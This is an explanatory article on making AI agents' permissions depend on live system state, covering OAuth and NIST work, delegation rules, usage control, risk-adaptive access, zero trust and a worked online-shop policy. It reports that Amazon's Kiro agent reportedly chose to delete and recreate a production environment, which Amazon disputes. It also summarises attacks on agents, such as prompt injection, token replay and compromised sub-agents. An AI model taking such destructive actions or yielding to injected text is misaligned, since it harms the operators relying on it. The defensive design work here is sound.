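# Conditioning AI agent permissions on live system state

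## How AI agents get permissions from their identity

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function the program can call, such as a database query, a server command or a request to another company's service. Because these actions have real effects, whoever runs an agent has to decide which ones it may take. They nearly always use identity-based authorization, which grants permissions based on the account the agent runs under, the role attached to that account and the token it holds. A state-conditioned permission also requires the systems the agent acts on to be in a specified condition. For example, an agent that may normally deploy code would lose that permission while the website is down. State-conditioned permissions still require identifying the agent, so they add a check to identity-based authorization.

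Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually with a password, a cryptographic key or a certificate. Authorization determines what that caller may do. At a cash machine, the card and PIN authenticate the customer, and the daily withdrawal limit is part of their authorization.

Most organizations use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators attach permissions to a role such as "database administrator" and then assign that role to people or programs. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) instead decides each request based on properties of the caller, the resource and the action. For example, a rule might let members of the payments team read payment records from their own region. ABAC rules can also include conditions unrelated to the caller, such as the time of day.

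### One decision, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an operations agent to keep its catalogue, basket and checkout working. The agent can read telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that record a system's condition), restart a service, roll back a release to the previous version of the code, deploy new code, and delete data. These five powers are its permission ceiling, the most it may ever do, which the people responsible for it set in advance. Their risks differ greatly. A needless restart interrupts the shop for a few seconds, a bad deployment can take the checkout down for an hour, and deleted data may never come back. When something of that kind disrupts the service, operations staff call it an incident, which lasts until they declare the service healthy again.

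Suppose that at 14:00 on a Tuesday the agent sets out to deploy a new version of the checkout.

The agent first needs a credential. When its process starts, an identity service checks facts about the process that are hard for an impostor to fake, such as the machine it runs on and the software image it started from. The service then issues a signed document identifying the process as the shop's operations agent.

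The next step sets the agent's scope. The agent sends its credential to an authorization server, which looks up the agent's role and returns an access token, a signed piece of data that a program shows to a service in place of a password. The agent often also acts under delegation, meaning a person or another program has let it use some of their rights on their behalf. A good token records both the agent and whoever delegated to it. For this deployment, the token might hold the following.

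| Field | Value | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | operations agent | who is acting |
| Acting for | on-call engineer | whose authority the agent is using |
| Audience | deployment service | where the token works |
| Scope | deploy code, checkout service | which action, on which resource |
| Expiry | 15:00 | how long the token lasts |

The agent now calls the deployment tool and presents the token. An enforcement point intercepts the call and passes the details to a decision point, which evaluates the request against policy and returns permit or deny. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. Small systems often put both components in one program.

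*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway of this sort for agents, with a longer list of checks than most. The gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry, then checks that the token has not been revoked, has calls left in its budget, names the agent presenting it, and matches the requested action and resource. At 14:01 every check passes, the decision point returns a permit decision, and the deployment goes through.

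By design, the language model has no part in that decision. Text that the model reads in a log file or on a web page can contain instructions from an attacker, a technique known as prompt injection. If the model enforced its own permissions, an attacker who could manipulate the model could also bypass them.

### What the standards establish

OAuth 2.0 (version 2.1 is in draft) is the usual standard for the token. It specifies how servers generate, protect and deliver access tokens, and an extension called token exchange lets a service swap one token for another that records the chain of delegation. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to establish who the human user is. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies software by giving each running workload a cryptographic identity, and a program called SPIRE issues and automatically rotates those identities. In the shop,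 SPIFFE would supply the agent's credential, and OAuth would supply the token with its scope. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, also relies on OAuth.

None of this was designed for language models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work out how well it suits them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding concept paper released in draft for comment in February 2026, describes a possible demonstration project. The paper lists the standards above as candidates, along with SCIM, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an attribute-based standard that represents policies as a graph. The project would also apply NIST's existing guidance on zero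 trust, an approach in which systems do not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network.

One of the concept paper's many questions comes close to state-conditioned permissions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an organization can update authorization policies dynamically "when an agent context changes". Their example is an agent that gains access to new tools and data, which is a change in the agent rather than in the systems it acts on. NGAC is the closest thing on their list to a mechanism for responding to changes in those systems, because it supports policy updates triggered by events.

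The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments and still invites feedback on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre eventually wants to produce a practice guide that shows worked implementations with commercial products.

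### What identity does well, and how often it is missing

Suppose the shop adds a second agent, which handles refunds. With separate identities, the shop can give the refunds agent access to payments but not to deployments. If the refunds agent starts behaving oddly, staff can revoke its credentials without stopping the operations agent. If a customer's order history is deleted, staff can check the logs to see which agent deleted it and on whose authority. A rule about the state of the system, such as "no deployments during an incident", can do none of this, because it applies to everyone equally and doesn't record who tried to deploy.

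These benefits depend on each agent having its own identity, and many don't. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on comments about the concept paper, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people sharing their own passwords with agents as a common pattern. The log then shows the person even when the agent acted. They also warn about API keys and bearer tokens, which anyone who obtains them can use. One remedy is to bind a token to its holder so that a thief can't use it from elsewhere.

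Surveys suggest the problem is widespread. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity. Excess access is also common. Cequence, a company that sells protection for APIs and agents, reports that 94% of IT and security leaders are confident their agents have no more access than they need, while 33% actually provision agents with least privilege, meaning only the rights the task requires. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed the 202 respondents on Cequence's behalf, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Cequence has a commercial interest in publicizing this gap, but both figures come from the same respondents.

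### When agents delegate to other agents

Identity gets harder to manage when one agent hands work to another. The shop's operations agent might start a sub-agent to search the logs for the cause of an error. That sub-agent only needs to read telemetry, so its token should grant fewer permissions than its parent's.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state the rule exactly. Let a parent token cover action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e*, and *d* further delegations remaining. A child token, marked with primes, is valid only if

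*a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e*, *d′ < d*.

The child keeps the same action and resource, can never have more calls or time than its parent, and always has fewer delegations left. Because *d* falls at every step, every chain must end.

Popular frameworks for building agents enforce nothing like this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, began from a harsh assumption, that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and examined whether the surrounding software would still contain the damage. They considered four attacks:

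- tricking an agent into misusing authority it rightly holds, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem;
- stealing a token and replaying it from somewhere else;
- using injected text to obtain permissions beyond the task;
- compromising a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

They ran a real LangGraph workflow with a scripted component in place of the model, inspected the tool-running code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen stopped none of the four attacks. MCP partly protected against replay, because each token works only at the server named in it, but did not protect against the other three attacks.

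Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. It ties every token to one workload, narrows the token's permissions at each delegation and checks every call outside the model. They measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could reach in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, over 2,000 randomly generated delegations. When one broad token was passed along unchanged, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average, exactly the actions its task covered. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

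The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because the broad token opens everything by construction and 8,100 is just the size the experimenters gave their environment. They put more weight on the finding that reach under the broker stays the same however large the environment grows. The experiment used no live model. The experimenters report one weakness in the broker, which is that a stolen token can be reused by a thief who can also present the victim's workload identity. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the four frameworks. Their company, VotalAI, sells a product built on the same principles.

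The finding about defaults is better supported, because others have reached it separately. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an audit in which Mellafe Zuvic found that none of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit re-authorizes each call with its actual arguments by default. They also cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which Zhou and colleagues found that over 40% exposed tools with no authentication. All 119 of the OAuth-enabled servers the team tested had at least one authentication flaw.

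Plenty of ordinary identity work remains, and it is probably the better place for many organizations to start, but it would leave one gap. Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements for a well-governed system: traceable delegation, narrowing at each hop, tokens bound to their holder, short lifetimes, key rotation, prompt revocation, a tamper-evident audit log and enforcement outside the model. All eight concern the credential or the path of the call, so an organization could meet them all and still let its agent deploy code during an outage.

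### The same token during an outage

In the Tuesday example, the checkout starts failing for a third of customers at 14:20, and the on-call staff declare an incident. At 14:25 the agent requests another deployment, using the token it got at 14:00. The signature is valid, the token has 35 minutes left, and nobody has revoked it. The agent, action and resource all match. The decision point permits this request, as it did the one at 14:01, because no field in the token describes the shop's condition.

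Shorter token lifetimes don't help much here. If the token had lasted five minutes, the agent would have requested a new one and received the same scope, since its role had not changed. Revocation works if someone remembers to do it, but revoking all the agent's access would also stop it from reading telemetry and rolling back the faulty release, which the staff may want it to do at 14:25.

Some designs do adjust an agent's permissions as it runs. The AGENTCAP system of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao keeps a trust score for each agent, starting by default at 0.8. Every anomalous outcome, such as a denied request, cuts the score by 30%, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write permission after the second anomaly, and after the third the system revokes all its permissions and isolates it. These cuts are triggered by the agent's own conduct, so a well-behaved agent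 keeps its full score even during a checkout outage.

Identity checks don't account for the current state of the system. This mattered less when people did the work, because an engineer with permission to deploy can see that the site is down and will usually wait. When an AI agent takes over the engineer's work, the identity check does not replace the engineer's judgement about timing.

Many companies report doing this. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, a security company whose business is limiting what systems can reach on a network. Of these respondents, 70% said their organizations now leave to AI some choices and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns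 AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 29% of respondents were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. The 29% is the better guide for the shop's agent, since the 70% covers decisions of every size.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a shift in the other direction, based on VentureBeat's own polling of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that allowed certain production changes after automated checks alone, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, still a majority. Differences in who responded probably explain part of the 19-point fall, and the question combines current practice with plans.

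### The Kiro outage

In a widely reported failure, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down in mid-December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which had production access. Amazon disputes much of that account.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. One of the four said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays the Financial Times' account that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

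Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company also objects to the word "outage".

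The two accounts differ less than the tone of the dispute suggests. In both, the access controls let a destructive action through because the role allowed it. Amazon blames the role, while the newspaper's sources blame the decision to let an agent use it unsupervised. If Amazon is right, a correctly configured role would have been enough to prevent the action, and the case is an argument for doing identity-based authorization properly. The sources also say the agent was there to fix an existing problem, which matters for state-conditioned permissions. A rule that withdrew permission to delete whenever the service was unhealthy might have blocked the action, but only if the telemetry already showed the problem when the agent acted. Amazon's statement gives no readings from that time.

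Amazon's safeguards since then include mandatory peer review for production access. Like the shop's engineer, a reviewer can notice that now is a bad moment. But review has a drawback that grows with the number of requests. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

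## Access control that depends on conditions, from usage control to zero trust

Security researchers were tying permissions to circumstances long before AI agents existed, and their models contain most of the logic behind a rule like "no deployments during an incident". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to current evidence that justifies it, and names usage control, attribute-based access control and zero trust among its foundations. These older models differ in what information enters the decision and in whether the decision point makes it only when a request arrives or again while the action is running.

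### Environment roles

*Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles* (Covington, Long and colleagues, 2001) addresses security for the Aware Home, a house full of sensors at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Parents there might want to let children use the intercom only on weekdays and only from the kitchen. Ordinary role-based access control could record that a user is a child, but not what day it is.

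They added a second kind of role, which describes the surroundings instead of a person. An administrator names an environment role, such as "weekdays", and writes the condition that activates it. Each permission then takes the form

⟨*p*, *r*, *E*⟩,

where *p* is the permission, *r* is a role the requester must hold, and *E* is a set of environment roles that must all be active at the time of the request. The online shop could write its deployment rule as ⟨deploy to checkout, operations agent, {checkout healthy}⟩.

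An environment role can depend on anything the system can measure accurately. In one example, a request arrives at 3:30 on a Monday afternoon, when the processor load is 74%, so the roles "weekdays", "business hours" and "high CPU load (over 70%)" are all active. Testing every role on every request would take too long, so the researchers planned a service that keeps a list of active roles and updates it when a sensor reports a change.

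Surroundings change faster than job titles, so Covington and colleagues had to consider how a role ends. One option was to re-evaluate roles at each request, which adds work every time. Another was to give each role a lifetime, so that "business hours", activated at 1 p.m., would last four hours. A lifetime works well for time-based roles because their end is known in advance. A role such as "checkout healthy" needs either a fresh check at each request or continuous monitoring, because a checkout failure can't be scheduled.

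They called writing the conditions "trivial" but found it hard to capture the readings securely and accurately. The system has to verify which sensor a reading came from, just as it has to verify a person's identity, so they added certificates and encryption to the software that carries the readings. They assumed that the sensors themselves were trustworthy, so this protects a reading on its way to the decision point but does not prevent someone from causing a sensor to produce a false reading.

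### Usage control

The environment-role rule settles what happens when a request arrives. A deployment can run for half an hour after that, and the conditions that justified it may not last that long. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, set out to cover the whole period of use. They had digital media in mind as much as computer security, with examples such as prepaid e-books and music that charges by the minute. Their model, UCON, has three kinds of test:

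- Authorizations compare attributes of the requester with attributes of the thing requested, such as a clearance level or a prepaid balance.
- Obligations are things somebody has to do, such as accepting a licence before use or keeping an advertisement open during it.
- Conditions concern the environment or the system as a whole. Park and Sandhu's examples include the time of day, system load, and a security status of "normal, high alert, under attack".

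The system can run each test before access begins, repeatedly during access, or both. Use can also change attributes, as when a pay-per-view service deducts the price from a customer's balance. Combining these options gives 16 basic models. Only two concern conditions, because checking a condition never updates an attribute.

For a requester *s*, an object *o* and a right *r*, the rules for conditions are

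allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preC(*s*, *o*, *r*)

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onC(*s*, *o*, *r*)

Here preC means that the required conditions hold before use, and onC means that they hold during use. The arrow after "allowed" points towards the condition, so the condition is necessary for access but not sufficient, and administrators can add it to their other requirements. The arrow after "stopped" points the other way, so a failed condition is enough to end the access. In Park and Sandhu's example, a day-shift worker may use certain files from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the system cuts off access at 4 p.m. even if the worker is in the middle of something.

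### A deployment stopped halfway

The same pattern fits the shop's operations agent. Suppose the shop writes this policy for deployments to the checkout.

| Part of the policy | Rule | When the system applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The requester is the operations agent and has at least one of its three daily deployments left | Before |
| Attribute update | Subtract one from the deployments left | Before |
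| Obligation | The agent has attached test results for the release | Before |
| Condition | Fewer than 2% of checkout attempts fail | Before, then every minute |

At 14:01 the agent asks to deploy a release to the 30 checkout servers, one server a minute. Its role matches, it has three deployments left, the test results are available, and 0.3% of checkouts are failing. The system permits the deployment and reduces the count to two, and the rollout begins.

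At 14:20 the checkout starts failing for a third of customers. At the next check the condition is false, so the system stops the rollout, with 19 servers on the new version and 11 still on the old one. When the agent requests another deployment at 14:25, its token is valid and it has two deployments left, but the system refuses because it also checks the condition before a deployment starts, and the condition is still false. Identity-based authorization alone would have allowed the request.

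UCON requires the condition to hold throughout the access, but Park and Sandhu leave the implementer to decide how often to check it. With a check every minute, the agent might update one more server after the trouble starts. Park and Sandhu also set aside where trustworthy and timely readings come from. Stopping the deployment leaves the shop running two versions at once, so the policy should still let the agent roll back.

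UCON's definition of a condition fits an operations agent badly. Park and Sandhu treat conditions as outside the requester's direct control, as the clock is for a music listener. But the shop's agent can change the checkout's error rate, and its release may well have caused the failures. The shop could instead treat the error rate as an attribute of the checkout, since UCON lets attributes change as a result of access. Park and Sandhu accept that the boundary between conditions and attributes is fuzzy, and note that an architect could class a computer's network address as either. For an agent with production access, classing health as an attribute is more accurate, because policy writers can then see that the agent is able to change it.

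Rechecking permissions during use also makes a policy harder to get right. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, restated UCON in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. *Specifying a Usage Control System* still identifies difficulties with continuous control, obligations and concurrency (several uses at the same time). For example, if two of the shop's agents are deploying when errors rise, the policy has to specify whether the system stops both.

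### Weighing need against risk

UCON never allows access when a condition fails, but risk-adaptive access control can allow it despite a danger if the reason for access is strong enough. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* is a concept paper about sharing classified information in military operations. It begins with the example of commanders in the field, who sometimes share secrets under poor security because their troops need the information. Computer systems, however, refused anyone without the right clearance, even when refusing might do more harm than sharing.

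The proposed process runs roughly as follows:

1. The system estimates the security risk from the people, the equipment, their surroundings and the information itself.
2. It compares that risk with the limit in the policy.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the system grants access, unless the policy also requires an operational need.
4. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether the policy lets need override that particular risk, and denies access if it doesn't.
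5. Where need matters, the system assesses it, perhaps by asking a supervisor to vouch for the requester, and then grants or denies access.
6. It records the decision and the reasons, so that administrators can improve later ones.

Because circumstances change the balance between need and risk, a cyberattack could tighten or loosen the rules under this proposal, and troops under heavy fire might get information they could never see otherwise. In the usual view of state-conditioned permission, trouble makes permissions shrink. During an outage, the shop needs to tighten some permissions and loosen others, because a new deployment becomes more dangerous and a rollback more urgent.

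According to the concept paper, one obstacle was that engineers had yet to develop meaningful and consistent risk calculations. The paper puts full implementation in "2016 and beyond".

### Fuzzy multi-level security

A team from IBM and the US Department of Defense did attempt the calculation. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, began with the traditional scheme for classified documents. Each document has a sensitivity level, each person has a clearance level, and people may read only what is at or below their own level. Cheng and colleagues replaced that cut-off with an estimate of expected damage:

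risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure

The organization then sets two boundaries. The system allows access below the soft boundary and denies it above the hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing, and counts the risk above the soft boundary against the reader's personal risk budget, which works like a credit limit.

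To estimate the probability, they first calculate a temptation index for a reader with clearance *s* and a document with sensitivity *o*:

TI = *a*^(*o* − *s*) / (*m* − *o*)

The constant *a* sets how steeply value rises from one level to the next, and *m* is a level so sensitive that no machine should make the decision. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability between 0 and 1:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(TI − *mid*)))

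Here *mid* is the index at which the probability reaches one half, and *k* controls how sharply the curve rises. The full model also includes the chance that somebody accidentally discloses a secret, which depends on how much they need that category of information.

The worked tables use *a* = 10, *m* = 11, *k* = 1 and *mid* = 3. For a reader with clearance 5, we ignore accidental slips and assume the organization has set its boundaries at 10,000 and 1,000,000 units of loss.

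| Document's level | Loss if disclosed | Temptation index | Probability | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Allow |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 26.9% | 269,000 | Allow with precautions, charge 259,000 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 25 | almost 100% | 10,000,000 | Deny |

The traditional scheme would refuse the documents at levels 6 and 7 alike.

Outside conditions affect access when somebody moves the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that guards its market research closely in good times but accepts a greater risk of leaks during a market crisis, when a lack of information could cost it far more than a leak. If its security officer raised the soft boundary to 300,000, the reader could open the level 6 document without any charge, even though neither the reader nor the document had changed.

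Nobody knows the true probabilities, and Cheng and colleagues concede that theirs are guesses. They argue that every access policy is a guess about the future and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. They require only that a higher index gives a higher probability.

That reply works if the organization only wants to rank requests from safer to riskier. But a budget adds risks together, and a boundary compares them with a fixed figure, so their sizes matter too. Those sizes depend heavily on constants nobody has measured. Changing *mid* from 3 to 1 raises the risk of the level 6 document from 269,000 to 731,000. It also raises the risk of the level 5 document from 5,600 to about 30,300, so the reader now has to use budget on something they have full clearance to see. Even with the original constants, the most trusted person opening the least sensitive document has an absurdly high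 4.7% probability of leaking it.

Cheng and colleagues present these as example values and expect organizations to tune them over time. Tuning requires a record of past leaks, but leaks are rare and often go unnoticed. Failed deployments are more common and easier to see, so the shop could probably estimate some of its probabilities from its own history. Still, records of engineers deploying on quiet afternoons would be little help in estimating the risk of an agent deploying during an outage.

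In *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, Clark, Tapiador and colleagues (2010) extended the approach to information whose sensitivity is uncertain or changes over time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises two practical concerns: a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect, and estimating the risk may be slow. The first is serious for an agent that can delete data, because closer auditing afterwards won't restore it.

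### Zero trust and its trust algorithm

Zero trust is the approach that large organizations are most likely to have met. In older networks, anyone who got past the outer defences could often move around freely. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's Special Publication 800-207, set out seven tenets for replacing that arrangement:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
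2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the organization's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Decide access by a dynamic policy that takes account of the observable state of the requester and its device, and possibly of behaviour and environment.
5. Monitor the integrity and security of all the organization's devices and other assets.
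6. Authenticate and authorize strictly before access, and keep re-evaluating trust afterwards.
7. Collect as much information as possible about assets, networks and communications, and use it to improve security.

A component called the policy engine makes each decision using what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm, of which they distinguish two kinds. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every requirement. A score-based algorithm weights each piece of evidence and compares the total confidence level with a threshold. If the score is too low, the system can reduce access instead of refusing it, for example by letting someone read a file but not change it.

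Criteria are safer than scores for a condition such as "the checkout is healthy". In a score-based system, a strong credential and a well-maintained device could outweigh a failing checkout, and the agent would deploy anyway.

Rose and colleagues also distinguish singular algorithms, which evaluate each request by itself, from contextual ones, which also use the requester's recent history. Suppose a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and one day opens more than 100. A singular algorithm could approve every request because each is within the employee's role, while a contextual one could raise an alert. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows, although singular ones can be faster.

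Zero trust resembles UCON in when it checks access. The system evaluates trust before granting a session, though Rose and colleagues say this evaluation may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately beforehand. During the session, the system can pause the connection to check again, or end it after a security alert.

### Whether zero trust already covers system state

Zero trust policies are dynamic and use live data. The inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the trust algorithm show how far these policies already make an organization's permissions depend on the state of its systems.

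| Input | What it covers about the requester and device | What it covers about the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | Operating system, software, patch level | Which resource the requester wants |
| Subject database | Identity, attributes, privileges, sometimes past behaviour | Nothing |
| Asset database | Software, integrity, location and patch level, compared with the device's record | Possibly a stored record, but the comparison concerns the requesting device |
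| Resource requirements | The authentication, location and configuration the requester must have | Sensitivity of the data |
| Threat intelligence | Suspicious traffic from the device | Nothing specific, only general news of attacks and malware |

Most of the inputs concern who is asking and from what device. They describe the resource mainly by its name and level of sensitivity, and none covers its error rate, its load or whether staff have declared an incident. The fourth tenet does refer to the observable state of the "application/service", but this probably means something that makes requests rather than the resource. Rose and colleagues use the phrase that way elsewhere, alongside users and devices.

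Zero trust can take some system state into account. Policies may consider "reported active attacks", activity logs give near-real-time feedback on the security of the organization's systems, and the data collected under the seventh tenet can supply context for a request. But these inputs concern security rather than whether a service is working. A faulty release can break a checkout service that is fully patched and free of intruders.

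The closest example is a public website that suddenly receives many requests from unknown or outdated browsers. Rose and colleagues suggest that this may be an automated attack and that the organization could limit requests from those clients. Here the state of the service does affect access, but only for clients that look suspicious. A well-behaved agent with a valid token would keep the same access as before.

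NIST's draft practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), has the same emphasis. It lists the requester's identity and role, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and the consistency of the user's behaviour as factors in access decisions. The only system health it lists is that of the requesting device.

So an organization could follow all seven tenets and still permit the shop's 14:25 deployment. It would, however, already have much of what it needs to refuse it, including a decision point, an enforcement point in front of each resource, a way to end a session midway, and a policy that can include environmental attributes. It could add the checkout's error rate as one more criterion without replacing the architecture.

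NIST's concept paper on agent identity would apply the same guidance to agents, so an organization that wants to change an agent's permissions when the checkout fails would still have to add that rule itself.

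## How a policy turns system state into permissions

To add such a rule, the shop needs two lists. The first is the agent's permission ceiling. The second names the actions that the shop's policy allows in each condition of its systems. At any moment, the agent may do only what is on both lists:

Eff(*t*) = C(agent) ∩ G(state at *t*)

C(agent) is the ceiling, and G(state at *t*) is the set of actions the policy allows in the systems' present state. The symbol ∩ means "the actions in both sets". Eff(*t*) is the agent's effective permissions, meaning what it may do now.

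### Why the shop needs both sets

The operations agent's ceiling contains five actions, from reading telemetry to deleting data, and the refunds agent's ceiling contains one, issuing refunds, so the policy covers six actions. On a quiet day G contains all six, because nothing about the shop's condition is a reason to forbid any of them. During an incident G contains only reading telemetry, restarting and rolling back.

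| Design | Operations agent, quiet day | Refunds agent, quiet day | Caller with no role, quiet day | Operations agent, incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Its five powers | Issue refunds | Nothing | Its five powers |
| G alone | All six actions | All six actions | All six actions | Read, restart, roll back |
| C ∩ G | Its five powers | Issue refunds | Nothing | Read, restart, roll back |

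C alone is identity-based authorization, which let the 14:25 deployment through. G alone would have stopped that deployment, but on a quiet day it would let the refunds agent, or even a stranger, delete the catalogue, because G does not depend on who is calling.

A shop could end up with G alone by accident if its staff trust the live checks so much that they give every agent one broad role. C then contains everything, so its intersection with G is G.

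The intersection also limits what an attacker gains by forging the state. Suppose that at 14:25 someone makes the failing checkout look healthy, so that G contains all six actions again. The operations agent gets its five powers back and can deploy during the outage, but it still can't issue refunds. Whatever G contains, C ∩ G is never larger than C, so the worst a false all-clear can do is return the shop to ordinary identity-based authorization. Under G alone, the same forgery would give all six actions to every caller. (A false alarm does the opposite and takes permissions away from legitimate agents, which is a permission-denial attack.)

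This protection weakens as the ceiling gets looser. If the operations agent rarely needs to delete data, removing the delete permission from C protects the shop against a forged reading, but forbidding deletion in G does not.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) strictly requires a fresh grant from the user to raise the ceiling. Signals received while the agent is running cannot raise it, even if they are good evidence of the agent's competence. Below the ceiling, the system can reduce permissions freely but needs evidence to increase them. Zhang and Zhang treat this evidence requirement as a way to make the agent more reliable, but they warn against relying on it for security because an agent may be able to manufacture the evidence.

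During an outage, the agent may need a permission it shouldn't normally have, such as permission to switch customers to a backup data centre. Under the intersection, the ceiling has to include that permission, and G has to withhold it until an incident begins. A forged alarm would then give the agent the permission, so the shop should probably also require a person's approval.

### The shop's policy, state by state

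The table below gives the shop's full policy. The thresholds are invented, and a real shop would set them from its own history.

| State | Example reading | Actions in G | Operations agent may | Refunds agent may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Load 55%, telemetry 10 seconds old, 0.3% of checkouts fail | All six | Use its five powers | Issue refunds |
| Load above 80% | Load 86% | Read telemetry, roll back, issue refunds | Read telemetry, roll back | Issue refunds |
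| Declared incident | Staff declare one at 14:20 | Read telemetry, restart, roll back | Read telemetry, restart, roll back | Do nothing |
| Telemetry older than 60 seconds | Last reading 95 seconds old | Read telemetry | Read telemetry | Do nothing |

Restarting a server at 86% load removes capacity when customers need it, so G excludes restarts in that state. During an incident, a restart may fix the problem, so G allows it but blocks refunds because the payment records may be wrong. When the telemetry is stale, the decision point can't determine which of the other rows applies, so the policy allows only the one action that is harmless in all of them.

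Two rows can apply at once. If load reaches 86% during an incident, the decision point keeps only the actions that both rows allow, which are reading telemetry and rolling back. A new row therefore can't restore a permission that another row removes, so staff can add a restriction without rereading the old ones. But restrictions accumulate. Ten independent rules that each block deployments 2% of the time would together block them about 18% of the time.

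That is a reason to permit some actions unconditionally. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to risk in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. The shop's policy allows reading telemetry in every row, which makes it a standing permission, but allows deleting data only in the first row.

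Many permissions have a numeric limit, and for those the intersection is the lower of the agent's ceiling and the policy's current limit. Suppose the refunds agent's ceiling is $200 per refund. If the policy allows $50 while payment errors are high, the agent may refund up to $50. If the policy allows $500 on a quiet day, the agent may still refund only up to $200.

### Stopping permissions from flickering

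The usage-control version of the shop's deployment rule had a single threshold, 2% of checkouts failing. When the failure rate hovers around that threshold, the agent keeps losing and regaining permission to deploy. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for restoring a permission than for withdrawing it. The shop now withdraws permission to deploy as soon as the failure rate reaches 5%, and restores it only after the rate has stayed below 2% for ten minutes.

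The next table compares this rule with a single 5% threshold, leaving aside the separate rule about declared incidents.

| Time | Checkouts failing | Deploy, with one 5% threshold? | Deploy, with hysteresis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:19 | 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 14:20 | 33% | No | No |
| 14:32 | 4.6% | Yes | No |
| 14:33 | 5.4% | No | No |
| 14:34 | 4.1% | Yes | No |
| 14:40 | 1.8% | Yes | No, ten minutes start |
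| 14:45 | 2.2% | Yes | No, count resets |
| 14:47 | 1.1% | Yes | No, ten minutes start again |
| 14:57 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |

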